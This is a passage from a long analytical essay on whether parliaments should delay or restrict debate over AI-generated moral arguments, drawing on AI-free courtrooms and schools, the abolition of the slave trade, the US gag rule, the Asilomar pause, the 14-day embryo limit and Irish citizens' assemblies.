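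An end date alone may achieve little if renewal is easy. If a six-month pause has an 80 per cent chance of renewal each time it expires, it will last two and a half years on average. At 95 per cent, the average is ten years. Parliament could allow only one renewal, so that a longer pause would require a new law. The committee would still need interim protection for fish, such as the freeze on new licences.

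### Keeping AI out of the room without banning its arguments

The strictest AI-free zone would forbid members to raise arguments that came from AI. The committee could then never debate the argument about hens, even if every member found it convincing. Supporters of the present law would lose less, because people worked out most of the arguments for it long ago.

Nobody could enforce such a ban fairly either. A reporter might get an argument from a chatbot and print it, and a constituent who read it might repeat it to a member. If the chair excluded that argument, people would lose the right to use it because a machine had stated it first. If the chair excluded only arguments that members admitted came from AI, the rule would penalize members for being honest about their sources.

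A session without AI is much less restrictive if members can bring in whatever they learned beforehand. A member can then present the hen argument and persuade the others, if they understand it well enough to explain it and answer questions.

Courts use both kinds of limit. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States, forbids jurors to do their own research, even in a dictionary. The stated reason is that outside information may be wrong or misleading and has not been "tested by the trial process". The instruction doesn't mention AI by name. Lawyers may still present arguments in court, where the other side can answer them. The committee's equivalent would be to hear the AI's brief in a public session, then deliberate without AI.

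In November 2026 a federal judge in Illinois, Nancy Rosenstengel, barred lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI while arguing before her or during a trial. A lawyer had read answers to nearly all her questions from his phone. According to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*, she wrote that there was no sign he had checked whether the answers were accurate or served his client. She considered reliance on AI contrary to the purpose of oral argument. As reported, her rule covers AI use in the courtroom and does not bar people from preparing with AI beforehand.

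The lawyer, Tom Applewhite, whose client was suing United States Steel, replied that AI could help employees challenge companies with far greater resources, as IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* reports. His reply is relevant to the second question, because an AI-free hearing will favour the fish farmers if they can afford expert speakers and a small animal-welfare group relies on AI. The committee could offset this by giving both sides time and staff to prepare.

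Such zones also depend on people obeying the rules in private. According to National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), no court is known to have overturned a civil verdict because jurors used AI, but such use has probably gone undetected. The article recommends that lawyers ask for jury instructions that name generative AI.

### AI-free sessions as comparison groups

An AI-free session can also help people find out whether AI changed their minds. Suppose parliament invites 200 citizens to discuss the fish bill, records their views and divides them at random into two groups of 100. Both groups get the same factual papers and equal time, but only one may consult an AI system.

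In an invented example, 40 per cent of each group supports the bill at the start. Afterwards, support is 48 per cent in the AI-free group and 63 per cent in the group that used AI. Discussion and reading probably account for a rise of 8 points, and AI for another 15. Without the AI-free group, parliament might have credited AI with all 23 points. With 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 points, so a 15-point gap is only just convincing. A committee of 20 members split in two would be far too small for this comparison.

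The order of the sessions affects what people can learn from them. An AI-free session at the beginning records what participants think before AI has influenced them. If the group that used AI meets again without it a week later, parliament can see whether the new opinions last and whether people can defend them unaided. If support falls back to 50 per cent, most of the change depended on having AI available. If it stays at 63 per cent, the change was more durable. The comparison can show that AI changed people's minds but not whether the change was moral progress, because people can hold a mistaken belief just as firmly as a correct one.

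A comparison with an AI-free group fails if the AI has already influenced everyone. Suppose AI raises support by 15 points among people who consult it. If half of the AI-free group consults it at home after the first survey, the measured gap shrinks to 7.5 points. If 86 per cent do, it is about 2 points, and if all of them do, it disappears. Parliament might then conclude that AI had no effect when it had affected both groups equally. If everyone had consulted it before the first survey, their starting opinions would also include its influence.

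The figure of 86 per cent is realistic for AI use in general. Off the Kuff's *A broader look at AI and schools* quotes a Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which that share of students said they had used AI for personal or school purposes during the 2024–25 school year. A student who uses a chatbot for homework may never have asked it about fish, so researchers can still find people whose views on a particular question AI has not yet influenced. They should ask participants about earlier AI use and record opinions before a new system becomes widespread, because they cannot collect those opinions later.

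The school bans of 2026 don't provide clean comparisons, though they look like large experiments of this kind. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports that the two largest US school districts both adopted sweeping restrictions. Their purposes are educational. New York wants younger students to develop critical thinking, creativity and communication before they turn to AI. Mayor Zohran Mamdani also wants children to "wrestle with tough problems on their own" (My Modern Met, *NYC Mayor Zohran Mamdani Announces One-Year AI Ban for K–8 Classrooms*, 2026).

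Illingworth (2026), in *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, reports that New York's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, while up to 50,000 older students may use five approved AI tools for a limited time each week. Comparing the two groups would confuse the effects of AI with the effects of age. Many of the younger children may also use AI at home, and Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, doubts that a district can switch it off completely even in its own schools. A better test would be to let randomly chosen schools keep supervised AI, compare children of the same age, and ask all of them what AI they use outside school.

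## What the campaign against slavery shows about delay and separate communities

Legislators used delays and restrictive rules of debate to resist the abolition of slavery long before anyone proposed such measures for AI. Britain's Parliament ended the country's slave trade fifteen years after the House of Commons first voted to end it. Votes and private letters from those years show how the delay worked.

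### The vote to abolish "gradually"

William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, asked the Commons in April 1791 to stop British ships from carrying enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. He lost heavily. Before he tried again on 2 April 1792, the public sent Parliament more than 500 petitions against the trade, according to *Henry Dundas* (Mullen, 2021). This time the home secretary, Henry Dundas, proposed adding the word "gradually" to the motion. MPs accepted his amendment by 193 votes to 125 and then passed the amended motion by a large majority.

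Three weeks later Dundas offered twelve resolutions. They would have ended the British trade on 1 January 1800, limited the age of the people ships could carry until then, and compensated merchants for their losses. MPs brought the date forward to 1 January 1796, and Dundas withdrew from the proceedings. The House of Lords then decided to hear its own witnesses. It heard them for six days, but the session ended without a vote on abolition, and by February 1793 Britain was at war with France.

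The later votes, which Mullen and McCarthy (2022), in *Bad History*, report between them, were often close:

| Date | Question | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1791 | Immediate abolition (Commons) | 88 for, 163 against | Defeated |
| April 1792 | Gradual abolition (Commons) | 230 for, 85 against | Passed, later with 1796 as the end date |
| May 1792 | A separate inquiry (Lords) | 63 for, 36 against | No vote on abolition followed |
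| 1794 | Ending the supply of enslaved people to foreign colonies (Commons) | 56 for, 38 against | The Lords postponed it |
| February 1795 | Adjourning a motion to enforce the 1796 date (Commons) | 78 for, 61 against | Motion put off |
| March 1796 | Abolition bill, third reading (Commons) | 70 for, 74 against | Defeated |
| 1805 | Abolition bill, second reading (Commons) | 70 for, 77 against | Defeated |
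| 1807 | Abolition act | Lords 100 to 36, Commons 283 to 16 | The trade became illegal on 1 May |

British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans into slavery between 1793 and the end of the trade, an average of nearly 40,000 a year. At that rate, they would have carried roughly 150,000 people in the four years between the end date MPs chose and the later one Dundas wanted.

### Whether Dundas delayed abolition or made it possible

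Mullen calls Dundas a "great delayer", mainly because of what Dundas did after 1792. In 1794 Dundas told Wilberforce that he had used all his influence to stop anyone from raising the subject, at least during the war. In March 1796 he told the Commons that the slave trade was unjust and inhumane, but that this was not the proper time to end it and that any plan needed the planters' cooperation. The abolition bill failed by four votes that day. Mullen thinks Dundas's speech and his allies among Scottish MPs decided the vote, and the main society of Caribbean planters and merchants thanked Dundas. Mullen estimates that Dundas personally delayed abolition from 1796 to 1805.

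McCarthy thinks this greatly overstates one politician's power. She points to the war, the uprising of enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), and opposition from the Lords and George III. Governments also left MPs free to vote as they wished on abolition. In March 1796, 12 Scottish MPs voted against the bill, one voted for it and 31 did not vote, which would be surprising if Dundas controlled them. The historian Tom Devine, in *Scapegoating of Henry Dundas on the issue of Scottish slavery is wrong*, likewise argues that circumstances made abolition almost impossible in the 1790s. In a later article, *Henry Dundas and Abolition of the British Slave Trade* (2023), McCarthy uses newly found archival evidence to argue that Dundas sincerely sought a way to end the trade.

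The two sides disagree less about 1792 than their titles suggest. Mullen accepts that immediate abolition would probably have failed that year and that the word "gradual" was an important precondition for the eventual act. Some of his best evidence comes from Stephen Fuller, who lobbied in London for Jamaica's planters and complained that without "the fatal word gradual" his side would have won a majority in the Commons.

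McCarthy and Mullen disagree more about whether the gradual plan could have worked. McCarthy cites the historian Dale Porter, who argued that the plan could have ended the trade by 1800 because the final date did not depend on the planters' consent. Mullen replies that Dundas repeatedly called the cooperation of colonial legislatures necessary, and that slaveholders dominated those legislatures. Later events support Mullen on this point. In 1797 Charles Ellis, a Jamaican planter in the Commons, persuaded Parliament to let the colonies improve conditions for enslaved people themselves, supposedly as a step towards ending the trade. By late 1804 only Barbados had attempted even a token law.

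Five more supporters in the chamber would have changed the result of the March 1796 vote, and Wilberforce complained that ten or twelve were in the country or at the opera. Dundas may therefore have decided the result in the Commons. But the Lords had already blocked a much narrower bill in 1794 and would probably have blocked this one too, so it is hard to blame him for most of the fifteen-year delay.

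On either reading, the delay had no binding end date. The Commons chose 1 January 1796, but its resolution had no legal force without the Lords, so the trade continued after that date. Dundas also wanted people who profited from the trade to help decide when it ended. The government had a stake in the trade too, because it bought about 13,400 enslaved men for its Caribbean regiments between 1795 and 1808. A modern slowdown would repeat these faults if its end date were not binding, or if an AI company's customers could decide whether the public was ready for the AI's moral advice.

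Although the date was not enforced, an MP later used it to try to hold his colleagues to their earlier decision. In a speech reprinted by African Business (2011), he reminded the Commons that it had once chosen 1796, and that even the statesman most anxious for delay had asked only for 1800. A vague promise to act when the time was right would have been harder to use this way.

The earlier calculation of when a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how long a mistake would last, and the two sides of the abolition debate would have disagreed sharply about that. A later Parliament could have repealed an abolition act, but it could not have given back the lives of people whom traders had carried to the plantations. Opponents, however, expected abolition to cause revolts and hand the Caribbean to France, which they saw as permanent losses. People who defend a practice can nearly always argue,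 as these opponents did, that ending it is the irreversible step.

### The gag rule and the 1808 clause

In the United States, opponents of slavery also sent petitions, 130,000 in a single year of the 1830s according to the US Capitol's *Gag Rule*. In May 1836 the House of Representatives adopted the gag rule, under which it set aside every petition about slavery without reading it aloud, printing it or sending it to a committee. According to *Gag Rule* on DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, members renewed the rule from 1837 to 1839 and in 1840 replaced it with a stricter one, under which the House refused to accept anti-slavery petitions.

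The first version covered all petitions about slavery, whichever side sent them, but in practice it burdened slavery's opponents, since slaveholders already had the laws they wanted and had little reason to petition. It therefore fails the second of the three earlier test questions, whether a rule treats both sides alike, and the 1840 version fails it openly. Supporters had respectable-sounding reasons for the rule. *Gag Rule in Congress* (Gruberg 2009) records that some northern Democrats thought the petitions inflammatory and dangerous to the Union, and also complained about the time they took. A parliament facing thousands of AI-written submissions could make the same complaint about time, though its clerk could group similar submissions instead of refusing them.

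The gag rule had no final end date. At first the House had to keep renewing it, which members did without much trouble, and the 1840 version became a standing rule. At the start of each session, John Quincy Adams, a former president who now sat in the House, proposed removing it. He also found ways round it. He once presented a petition, supposedly from a group of Georgians, asking the House to remove him as chairman of its foreign affairs committee. This drew members who supported slavery into a long argument with him, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' history pages. They then tried to censure him, but the House shelved the motion by 106 votes to 93.

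Adams finally won in 1844, by 108 votes to 80. He argued that silencing petitioners was unconstitutional whatever one thought of slavery, so a member could vote with him without becoming an abolitionist. This is good evidence that people who disagree about a moral question can still agree to reopen the debate. But Gruberg notes that northern Democrats' support for the rule had already weakened, so the argument may have succeeded partly because the politics had changed. Reopening the debate also did not free anyone by itself, and slavery remained legal in the southern states for another two decades.

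The US Constitution contained a rule that did have an end date. It barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808, though Congress could tax each import by up to ten dollars. A committee at the Constitutional Convention had proposed 1800, and Southern delegates got the date moved to 1808, as the Heritage Foundation's *Migration or Importation Clause* explains. The Constitution also ruled out amending the clause before then, so nobody could lawfully end this protection early, least of all the enslaved people themselves. The clause was a substantive safeguard because it protected a particular practice.

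The date nevertheless worked against the side that had bargained for it. Southern delegates hoped that opposition to the trade would fade over twenty years, but the Heritage Foundation's essay on the clause describes a growing expectation that Congress would act when the time came. James Wilson, a delegate from Pennsylvania, said at the time that he was pleased the clause would let Congress act after 1808, according to Constituting America's *Article I, Section 9, Clause 1 of the United States Constitution*. Congress passed its ban in 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The National Constitution Center calls the clause a fascinating exception because it had its own expiry date.

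The expiry date may have mattered less than this suggests. According to the Virginian judge Tucker, in *Blackstone's Commentaries*, every state had banned slave imports by 1803, although any of them could repeal its ban. Many slaveholders could accept a ban on imports because they would keep the people they already held and those people's children. An expiry date can stop a rule from lasting after people no longer support it, but this clause still protected the trade for two decades, and its expiry left slavery itself in place.

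### How Quaker meetings changed first

The Quakers, a Christian movement whose members settle shared business in meetings without taking votes, rejected slaveholding well before the wider society did, but it took them about a century. In the 1670s some Quakers who had seen slavery in the Caribbean began to ask whether Christians could own people. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery, which was sent from one meeting to the next without any of them acting on it. Many prosperous Quakers, including leading members, owned slaves.

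In 1758 the yearly meeting in Philadelphia barred Quakers who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business. It also sent members, among them the preacher John Woolman, to visit slaveholders at home and urge them to free the people they held. In 1776 it told local meetings to expel anyone who still refused. British Quakers then took the cause to the public, sending Parliament its first abolitionist petition in 1783. Many of them later joined a boycott of slave-grown sugar. According to Quakers in the World's *Anti-Slavery*, the boycott was led largely by women and at least 300,000 people took part.

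Being a small community gave the Quakers some advantages in opposing slavery. They could change the rules for their own members without first persuading a parliament or the planters. A member who refused to comply lost his place among people whose good opinion he valued. And once Quaker households had given up their slaves, it was hard to claim that respectable people could not live without them.

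However, the Jamaican assembly was also a separate community with its own rules, and it used its independence to defend the slave trade. The Quakers mostly made rules for themselves, while the assembly ruled a far larger population that had no say in its decisions. Separate communities are therefore safer places for moral experiments when the people who could be harmed are members and can leave. Enslaved people in Jamaica were not members and could not leave. Enslaved people had no say in Quaker meetings either, which may be one reason those meetings took so long.

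This history gives limited support to AI-free zones. A congregation or school that chose to work through moral questions without AI might reach a view that people elsewhere had missed, and others could learn from it. But the Quakers travelled, printed pamphlets and argued with everyone they could reach, so their success as reformers did not come from keeping outside ideas away. Their example supports letting a group set its own terms of discussion more than imposing the same restrictions on everyone.

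Quakers could be cautious too. According to Quakers in the World, it was a strategic compromise for many of them to campaign only against the slave trade and leave slavery itself for later. In the 1820s the male leaders of the movement still wanted slavery to end gradually, while two Quaker women, Elizabeth Heyrick and Anne Knight, led the demand for immediate abolition. Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

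### What argument did and did not do

In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson draws a more general conclusion from this history. She begins, according to the summary in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, with John Newton, a deeply religious man who worked in the slave trade without moral scruples. He felt horror at what he had done only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Newton had known the commandment to love his neighbour all along, so it is hard to believe that only the lack of an argument had kept him from seeing that the trade was wrong.

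Anderson thinks that power distorts moral judgement. People who benefit from an injustice have a motive to find reasons for it, and when the victims are weak, nobody makes those who benefit answer objections. Further argument does little to correct this bias, because the biased people also judge the argument. She places more weight on contention, meaning practical resistance such as petitions, boycotts, lawsuits and revolts, especially by the people whom the injustice harms, because it makes them harder to ignore. Social movements can also set up new ways of living and so show that their moral claims work in practice.

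In another lecture, *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) applies this to what followed emancipation. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour, and freed people fought over its terms. She argues that their resistance helped shape what people came to understand by freedom. If former masters had designed the experiment alone, they would probably have judged it mainly by how much sugar or cotton it produced.

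The debates in Parliament fit her view of argument fairly well. Thomas Grosvenor admitted in 1791 that the slave trade was "not an amiable trade", but compared it to the butcher's trade, which supplied people with mutton chops. Dundas publicly conceded the main moral point in 1796 and opposed the bill anyway, so an AI system that proved to him that the trade was unjust would have told him nothing new. When abolition passed, its supporters mostly argued that it served the national interest, according to the historian David Richardson, whom McCarthy quotes.

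AI would also have given defenders of the slave trade more arguments. Planters and merchants spent over £2,000 defending the trade in 1792 and 1793, twice what the abolitionists spent attacking it. If both sides had been able to use AI, the planters could have produced better speeches about ruined widows and rival French merchants, and their larger budget could have paid for more of them.

But argument did affect people who had less to lose than the planters. HistPhil (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons spread through Britain within a few years, followed by petitions from across the country. A sermon could persuade a shopkeeper to sign a petition or stop buying sugar, and the petitions put pressure on MPs. The Commons heavily defeated abolition in 1791 but backed a gradual version by a large majority in 1792, a change that is difficult to explain if moral persuasion had no effect.

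Resistance by enslaved people did not always help the cause in the short run either. HistPhil credits it with helping to revive the British movement in the early nineteenth century, but in the 1790s fear of the uprising in Saint-Domingue gave MPs a reason to vote for delay. The same uprising later weakened France in the Caribbean and removed one of the main objections to abolition. Anderson's claim that contention matters is consistent with this, but the uprising did not bring reform closer for about a decade.

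If she is broadly right, critics who say that safeguards would deny society better moral arguments may overestimate the loss. Parliaments often already have a sound argument but lack a reason to act on it. AI might do more good by gathering evidence, translating testimony or helping people with little money write petitions and lawsuits. A rule that kept it out of those tasks would do more harm than a delay before a committee vote. Her account is less encouraging for the farmed fish, because all the pressure on their behalf would have to come from people persuaded by argument.

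### Whether abolition was bound to come

This evidence comes from one campaign, mostly in one country, and nobody can test what would have happened in the 1790s without Dundas or the war. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the start of the British campaign to circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he points out that many civilisations kept slaves and some people questioned the practice, but only one lasting and successful movement against it ever arose. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent movements.

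Brown's point makes it harder to trust that open debate will reach the right answer in time. Most slaveholding societies had centuries to argue about slavery and never produced a movement to end it. His point also makes delay look riskier. If a reform depends on a rare combination of circumstances, waiting one parliamentary session can lose the chance for a generation, as may have happened when the Lords began their inquiry a few months before the war.

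Nearly everyone who studies the campaign against slavery today shares the abolitionists' values, so they count every year of delay as a loss. They are right about slavery, but misguided campaigns that delay stopped rarely become famous. In 1920, supporters of America's ban on alcohol could also have counted each year of obstruction by the brewers as a loss, but the country later repealed the ban.

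## Research pauses and citizens' assemblies

Parliament's delay over the slave trade had no binding end date, and people who profited from the trade helped prolong the delay. Some modern institutions that slowed or structured a contested decision avoided one or both of these faults.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, lectured in Sicily in 1971 on combining DNA from a bacterial virus with DNA from a monkey tumour virus. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people then argued about the hazards over beer until midnight. They had reason to worry, because many of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

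On 26 July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one gave bacteria a type of resistance gene that their species did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The letter also warned scientists not to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids lightly, but did not ask them to stop. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that the pause was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks.

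The conference met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Its members replaced most of the pause with a rule that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. They set out four levels of physical containment, according to *CRISPR as agent*, and still advised against a few experiments, such as cloning genes from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health modelled its 1976 guidelines on these recommendations.

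The pause lasted seven months. It ended on time partly because it was set to end with a meeting, which the organisers could schedule. If they had asked scientists to wait until the experiments were proved safe, the pause might have lasted much longer, since much of the evidence could only come from doing the experiments. Containment let the less risky work go ahead and produce that evidence. Over the following years the Institutes relaxed many of the rules because the work had turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident.

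Asilomar is a weaker precedent for moral questions. The organisers called the meeting to deal with biohazards, so scientists could agree on how to keep a bacterium inside a laboratory without agreeing on whether people should redesign living things. The scientists who asked for the pause also belonged to the profession that it restricted and that decided how it ended. They had equally strong motives to finish on time and to go easy on themselves. AI companies that ran a pause on their own systems' moral advice would have the same motives.

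### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's government faced a more plainly moral dispute after doctors began to create embryos outside the body through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Some people thought scientists should be free to study embryos that nobody would implant, and others thought any such research was wrong. The government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. Its 1984 report declined to say whether or when an embryo becomes a person, as *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts* explains. The report proposed allowing research up to the fourteenth day after fertilisation and banning it after that.

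At about that time the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people think no single individual exists yet. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* argues that a simple limit also helped to win public trust, and quotes Warnock's remark that "everyone can count to 14".

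The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 requires embryo research to stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The limit has no end date, and only Parliament can change it. *Identifying enabling strategies for effective public dialogue in human embryo research* (Beckett, Franklin and Rugg-Gunn, 2025) traces both the Act and the regulator it created, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to Warnock's inquiry.

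For most of its history the 14-day limit stopped almost nobody, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. They now can, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, reports that laboratories are destroying embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. Many scientists think studying later embryos would help them understand miscarriage and congenital disorders. So politicians accepted the limit when it restricted research very little, and by the time it began to hold research back, it was an established norm in many countries.

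In November 2024 the regulator itself recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Two years later the existing limit was still in force. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (2026), Baroness Deech, who once chaired the regulator, complained that Parliament had updated the Act by statute only once, in 2008. The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the limit and held a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people as part of its review. On its *Public dialogue* page, updated in December 2026, the Council still asks whether it is time to revisit the rule.

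Whether the original case for the limit still holds depends on which reason is considered. In the same Lords debate, the Bishop of Chelmsford accepted that research between 14 and 28 days might lead to treatments, but she opposed an extension because she thinks individuality matters to moral status (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026). Her reason is as strong or weak as it was in 1984, because better laboratory methods have not changed when the primitive streak appears.

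*When to create embryos or organoids for research* makes the more basic criticism that neither of the main views of moral status supports a 14-day limit. If embryos matter because they are human or could become people, creating them for research is wrong on the first day too. If they matter only once they have capacities such as feeling, 14 days is far too early to stop.

This is a good objection to treating day 14 as a moral discovery. It is weaker against the limit as a compromise, which only has to be a rule that people on both sides can live with. The two sides still disagree, so they still need a compromise, though 28 days might work just as well. Supporters of 14 days can answer that if Parliament changes the limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient, the public may trust the next limit less.

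The Netherlands recently used the same limit to make creating embryos for research acceptable. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos solely for research. Previously, they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. The new law forbids them to keep the embryos for more than 14 days or implant them in a womb. The bill passed by three votes, so it might well have failed without those restrictions. Most Christian-party opponents still rejected it, and a senator from the radical-right PVV called it morally unacceptable to create embryos for research and then destroy them, according to Infostart's *A holland parlament jóváhagyta az emberi embriók kutatási célú létrehozását* (2026).

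People therefore disagree about whether loosening or tightening the law would be progress. A scientist may think the British limit has delayed a humane reform, while someone who believes that embryos have full moral standing would call a stricter law progress.

### What happens when nobody decides

The two restrictions differ most in what happens if people fail to agree. If the scientists at Asilomar had gone home without a plan, researchers would have had no later date to wait for and could have ended their voluntary pause. If the British Parliament does nothing, the 14-day limit stays. Opponents of an extension can therefore win by keeping the subject off Parliament's timetable, as opponents of abolition did in the 1790s.

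Adding an expiry date to the Act might not have helped those who want research allowed beyond 14 days. When a law expires, legislators can reconsider all of it, including the permission to do research in the first 14 days. Deech, who supports reform, warned that legislators might "pile in with restrictions" once they reopened the law. She suggested letting ministers extend the limit through a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament normally accepts or rejects without amending. Parliament could then reconsider the limit without reopening the rest of the Act. The fish committee could write its review clause the same way, so that a vote on the length of the wait would not also reopen the rule requiring a second brief.

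The HFEA acknowledges that some people accept the present limit but want more research on the first 14 days before anyone extends it. This demand sounds like Dundas's claim that the proper time had not yet come. The demand could be fair if its supporters said which findings would satisfy them and who would check.

The limit also shows how a precise rule can miss a new technology. Scientists can now grow embryo models from stem cells, which imitate early development but may skip stages, so counting days from fertilisation makes little sense. British law doesn't cover them. Australia's regulators treated such models as embryos, and the Nuffield Council says this effectively halted the research there. A waiting rule for "moral arguments written by AI" would have the same problem once people and AI systems routinely wrote arguments together. It would delay almost nothing if it covered only text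 written entirely by AI, and nearly everything if it covered any text AI had helped write.

### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum. Several times since 2012, it has first asked a specially chosen group, made up mostly or entirely of members of the public, to study a proposed change.

The Convention on the Constitution had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chairman. A polling company chose the citizens at random from the electoral register, balancing them by gender, age, region and social class. They considered same-sex marriage over one weekend in April 2013. The timetable in the report of the Convention on the Constitution (2013) shows how they worked:

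- lawyers and a family therapist explained the present law and the research, and answered questions;
- three groups in favour of same-sex marriage had half an hour, and then three religious groups against it had half an hour;
- members talked in small groups, and each table reported to the whole room;
- on Sunday members reviewed the draft ballot paper, put last questions to the experts and voted.

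Each side got half an hour. According to Marriage Equality's *Campaigners Welcome Constitutional Convention's "Historic" Endorsement of Equal Marriage* (2013), however, more than three quarters of over 1,000 public submissions favoured same-sex marriage. If the organisers had divided the time in proportion to the submissions, opponents would have had less than a quarter of it.

The BBC's *Opinion group votes in favour of gay marriage in Ireland* reported that 79 per cent of members voted for change and 18 per cent against. Members also preferred, by 78 to 17, an amendment requiring the state to pass a marriage law over one allowing it to, which would have left the timing to later politicians.

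The government had promised to answer each report within four months. It answered this one on 17 December 2013, about six months after the date on the report, and held the referendum in May 2015. The government missed its deadline, but having one made it harder for ministers to ignore an awkward recommendation.

For abortion, the government set up a new Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge, with no politicians. Since 1983 the constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. Members spent five weekends on the subject in 2016 and 2017. They voted to replace that provision, and 64 per cent wanted the law to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee studied their proposals before the government called a referendum for May 2018.

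Voters approved both of these changes, but they have also rejected proposals that such bodies supported:

| Referendum | What the deliberative body recommended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015, same-sex marriage | Change, by 79 per cent to 18 | 62 per cent yes |
| May 2015, lower minimum age for presidents | Change, by a narrow majority | 73 per cent no |
| May 2018, removing the constitutional ban on abortion | Replace the provision and let parliament legislate | 66 per cent yes |
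| March 2024, families not based on marriage | Protect family life outside marriage too | 68 per cent no |
| March 2024, care in the home | Oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care | 74 per cent no |

The two votes of May 2015 took place on the same day and followed recommendations from the same Convention. The Convention's approval was not enough by itself to pass a proposal.

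The votes of March 2024 followed another assembly, on gender equality, which finished in 2021. The family amendment would have extended constitutional protection from marriage to "other durable relationships", and critics complained that nobody could say which relationships would count. The government's care amendment would have replaced a passage about women's duties in the home with a promise that the state would "strive" to support family care, which was weaker than the assembly's proposal. The earlier Convention had also asked for more in 2013, saying the state should provide "a reasonable level of support", according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Convention Reports & Recommendations*.

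Some people voted no because the care amendment promised carers too little, and others because they distrusted the whole change, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the assembly's recommendation. The case shows that careful deliberation can lose much of its value if politicians rewrite the proposal afterwards. A parliament that asked citizens to consider an AI's moral argument could reduce this risk by putting the citizens' own wording to the vote, or by sending its changes back to them for comment.

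### Whether the assemblies caused the change

Ireland legalized same-sex marriage after the Convention recommended it, and Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, lists the change among the results of the Convention's recommendations. But the public may already have been ready for it. Marriage Equality, which campaigned for the reform, said that polls at the time matched the Convention's vote. A couple was also challenging the ban in court. Without the Convention, Ireland might have reached the same law through a court ruling or a later referendum.

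The Convention's majority was 17 points larger than the referendum's. Members may have changed their minds during the weekend. But the citizens who accepted an invitation may also have been more liberal than those who refused, and a third of the members were politicians. With only 66 citizens, chance could also move the result by about 12 points either way. Separating these causes would require an earlier vote and a comparison group.

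Abortion is similar. Assembly members and voters answered different questions, so the assembly's 64 per cent and the public's 66 per cent are less comparable than they look. The public could have followed the assembly, or both could have reflected a change that had been under way for decades.

Still, Ireland is evidence against the claim that structured delay must preserve existing morality. About two years passed between the Convention's vote and the marriage referendum, and about one between the assembly's vote and the abortion referendum. Both reforms overturned positions that the Catholic Church had long defended. The process may have sped them up, slowed them down or made little difference, but it did not stop them. It also helped that people who wanted change could campaign and vote, which fish and embryos cannot do.

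### Assemblies that use AI

People gathered and presented the arguments in these Irish debates, so the debates provide little evidence about an assembly in which AI supplies many of the arguments. If both sides asked the same AI system to write their speeches, equal speaking time would not give members two independent sources. An error made by the system could appear in both speeches, and members might be more likely to believe it because both sides said it.

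A few assemblies have begun to use AI, mostly for practical tasks. The organisers of a Finnish pilot on energy consumption in winter 2025 tried using it to write questions for experts and to summarise and edit the members' statement. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* used language models to reconstruct from transcripts how each delegate's views developed. Similar records from Ireland would have helped to show when members changed their minds, though not necessarily why.

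The best-documented case comes from Kirklees in northern England, where small groups of residents discussed local climate policy, some with AI assistants that had information about the area. According to the University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026), council climate officers and a researcher rated the proposals without knowing which group had written them, and on average judged those written with AI to be about 37 per cent better. The groups still needed human facilitators, and the report warns that the assistants may interrupt the flow of discussion and make people less confident.

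This is some evidence that AI can help ordinary people make better-informed proposals. But the raters were judging policy quality, and council officers may prefer proposals that fit the way the council already works. They might have given a lower mark to a group that questioned the policy's aims. The trial was also about local climate action, where a good answer depends heavily on facts about buildings, roads and budgets, so it doesn't show whether an assistant would improve a group's judgement about abortion or the treatment of animals.

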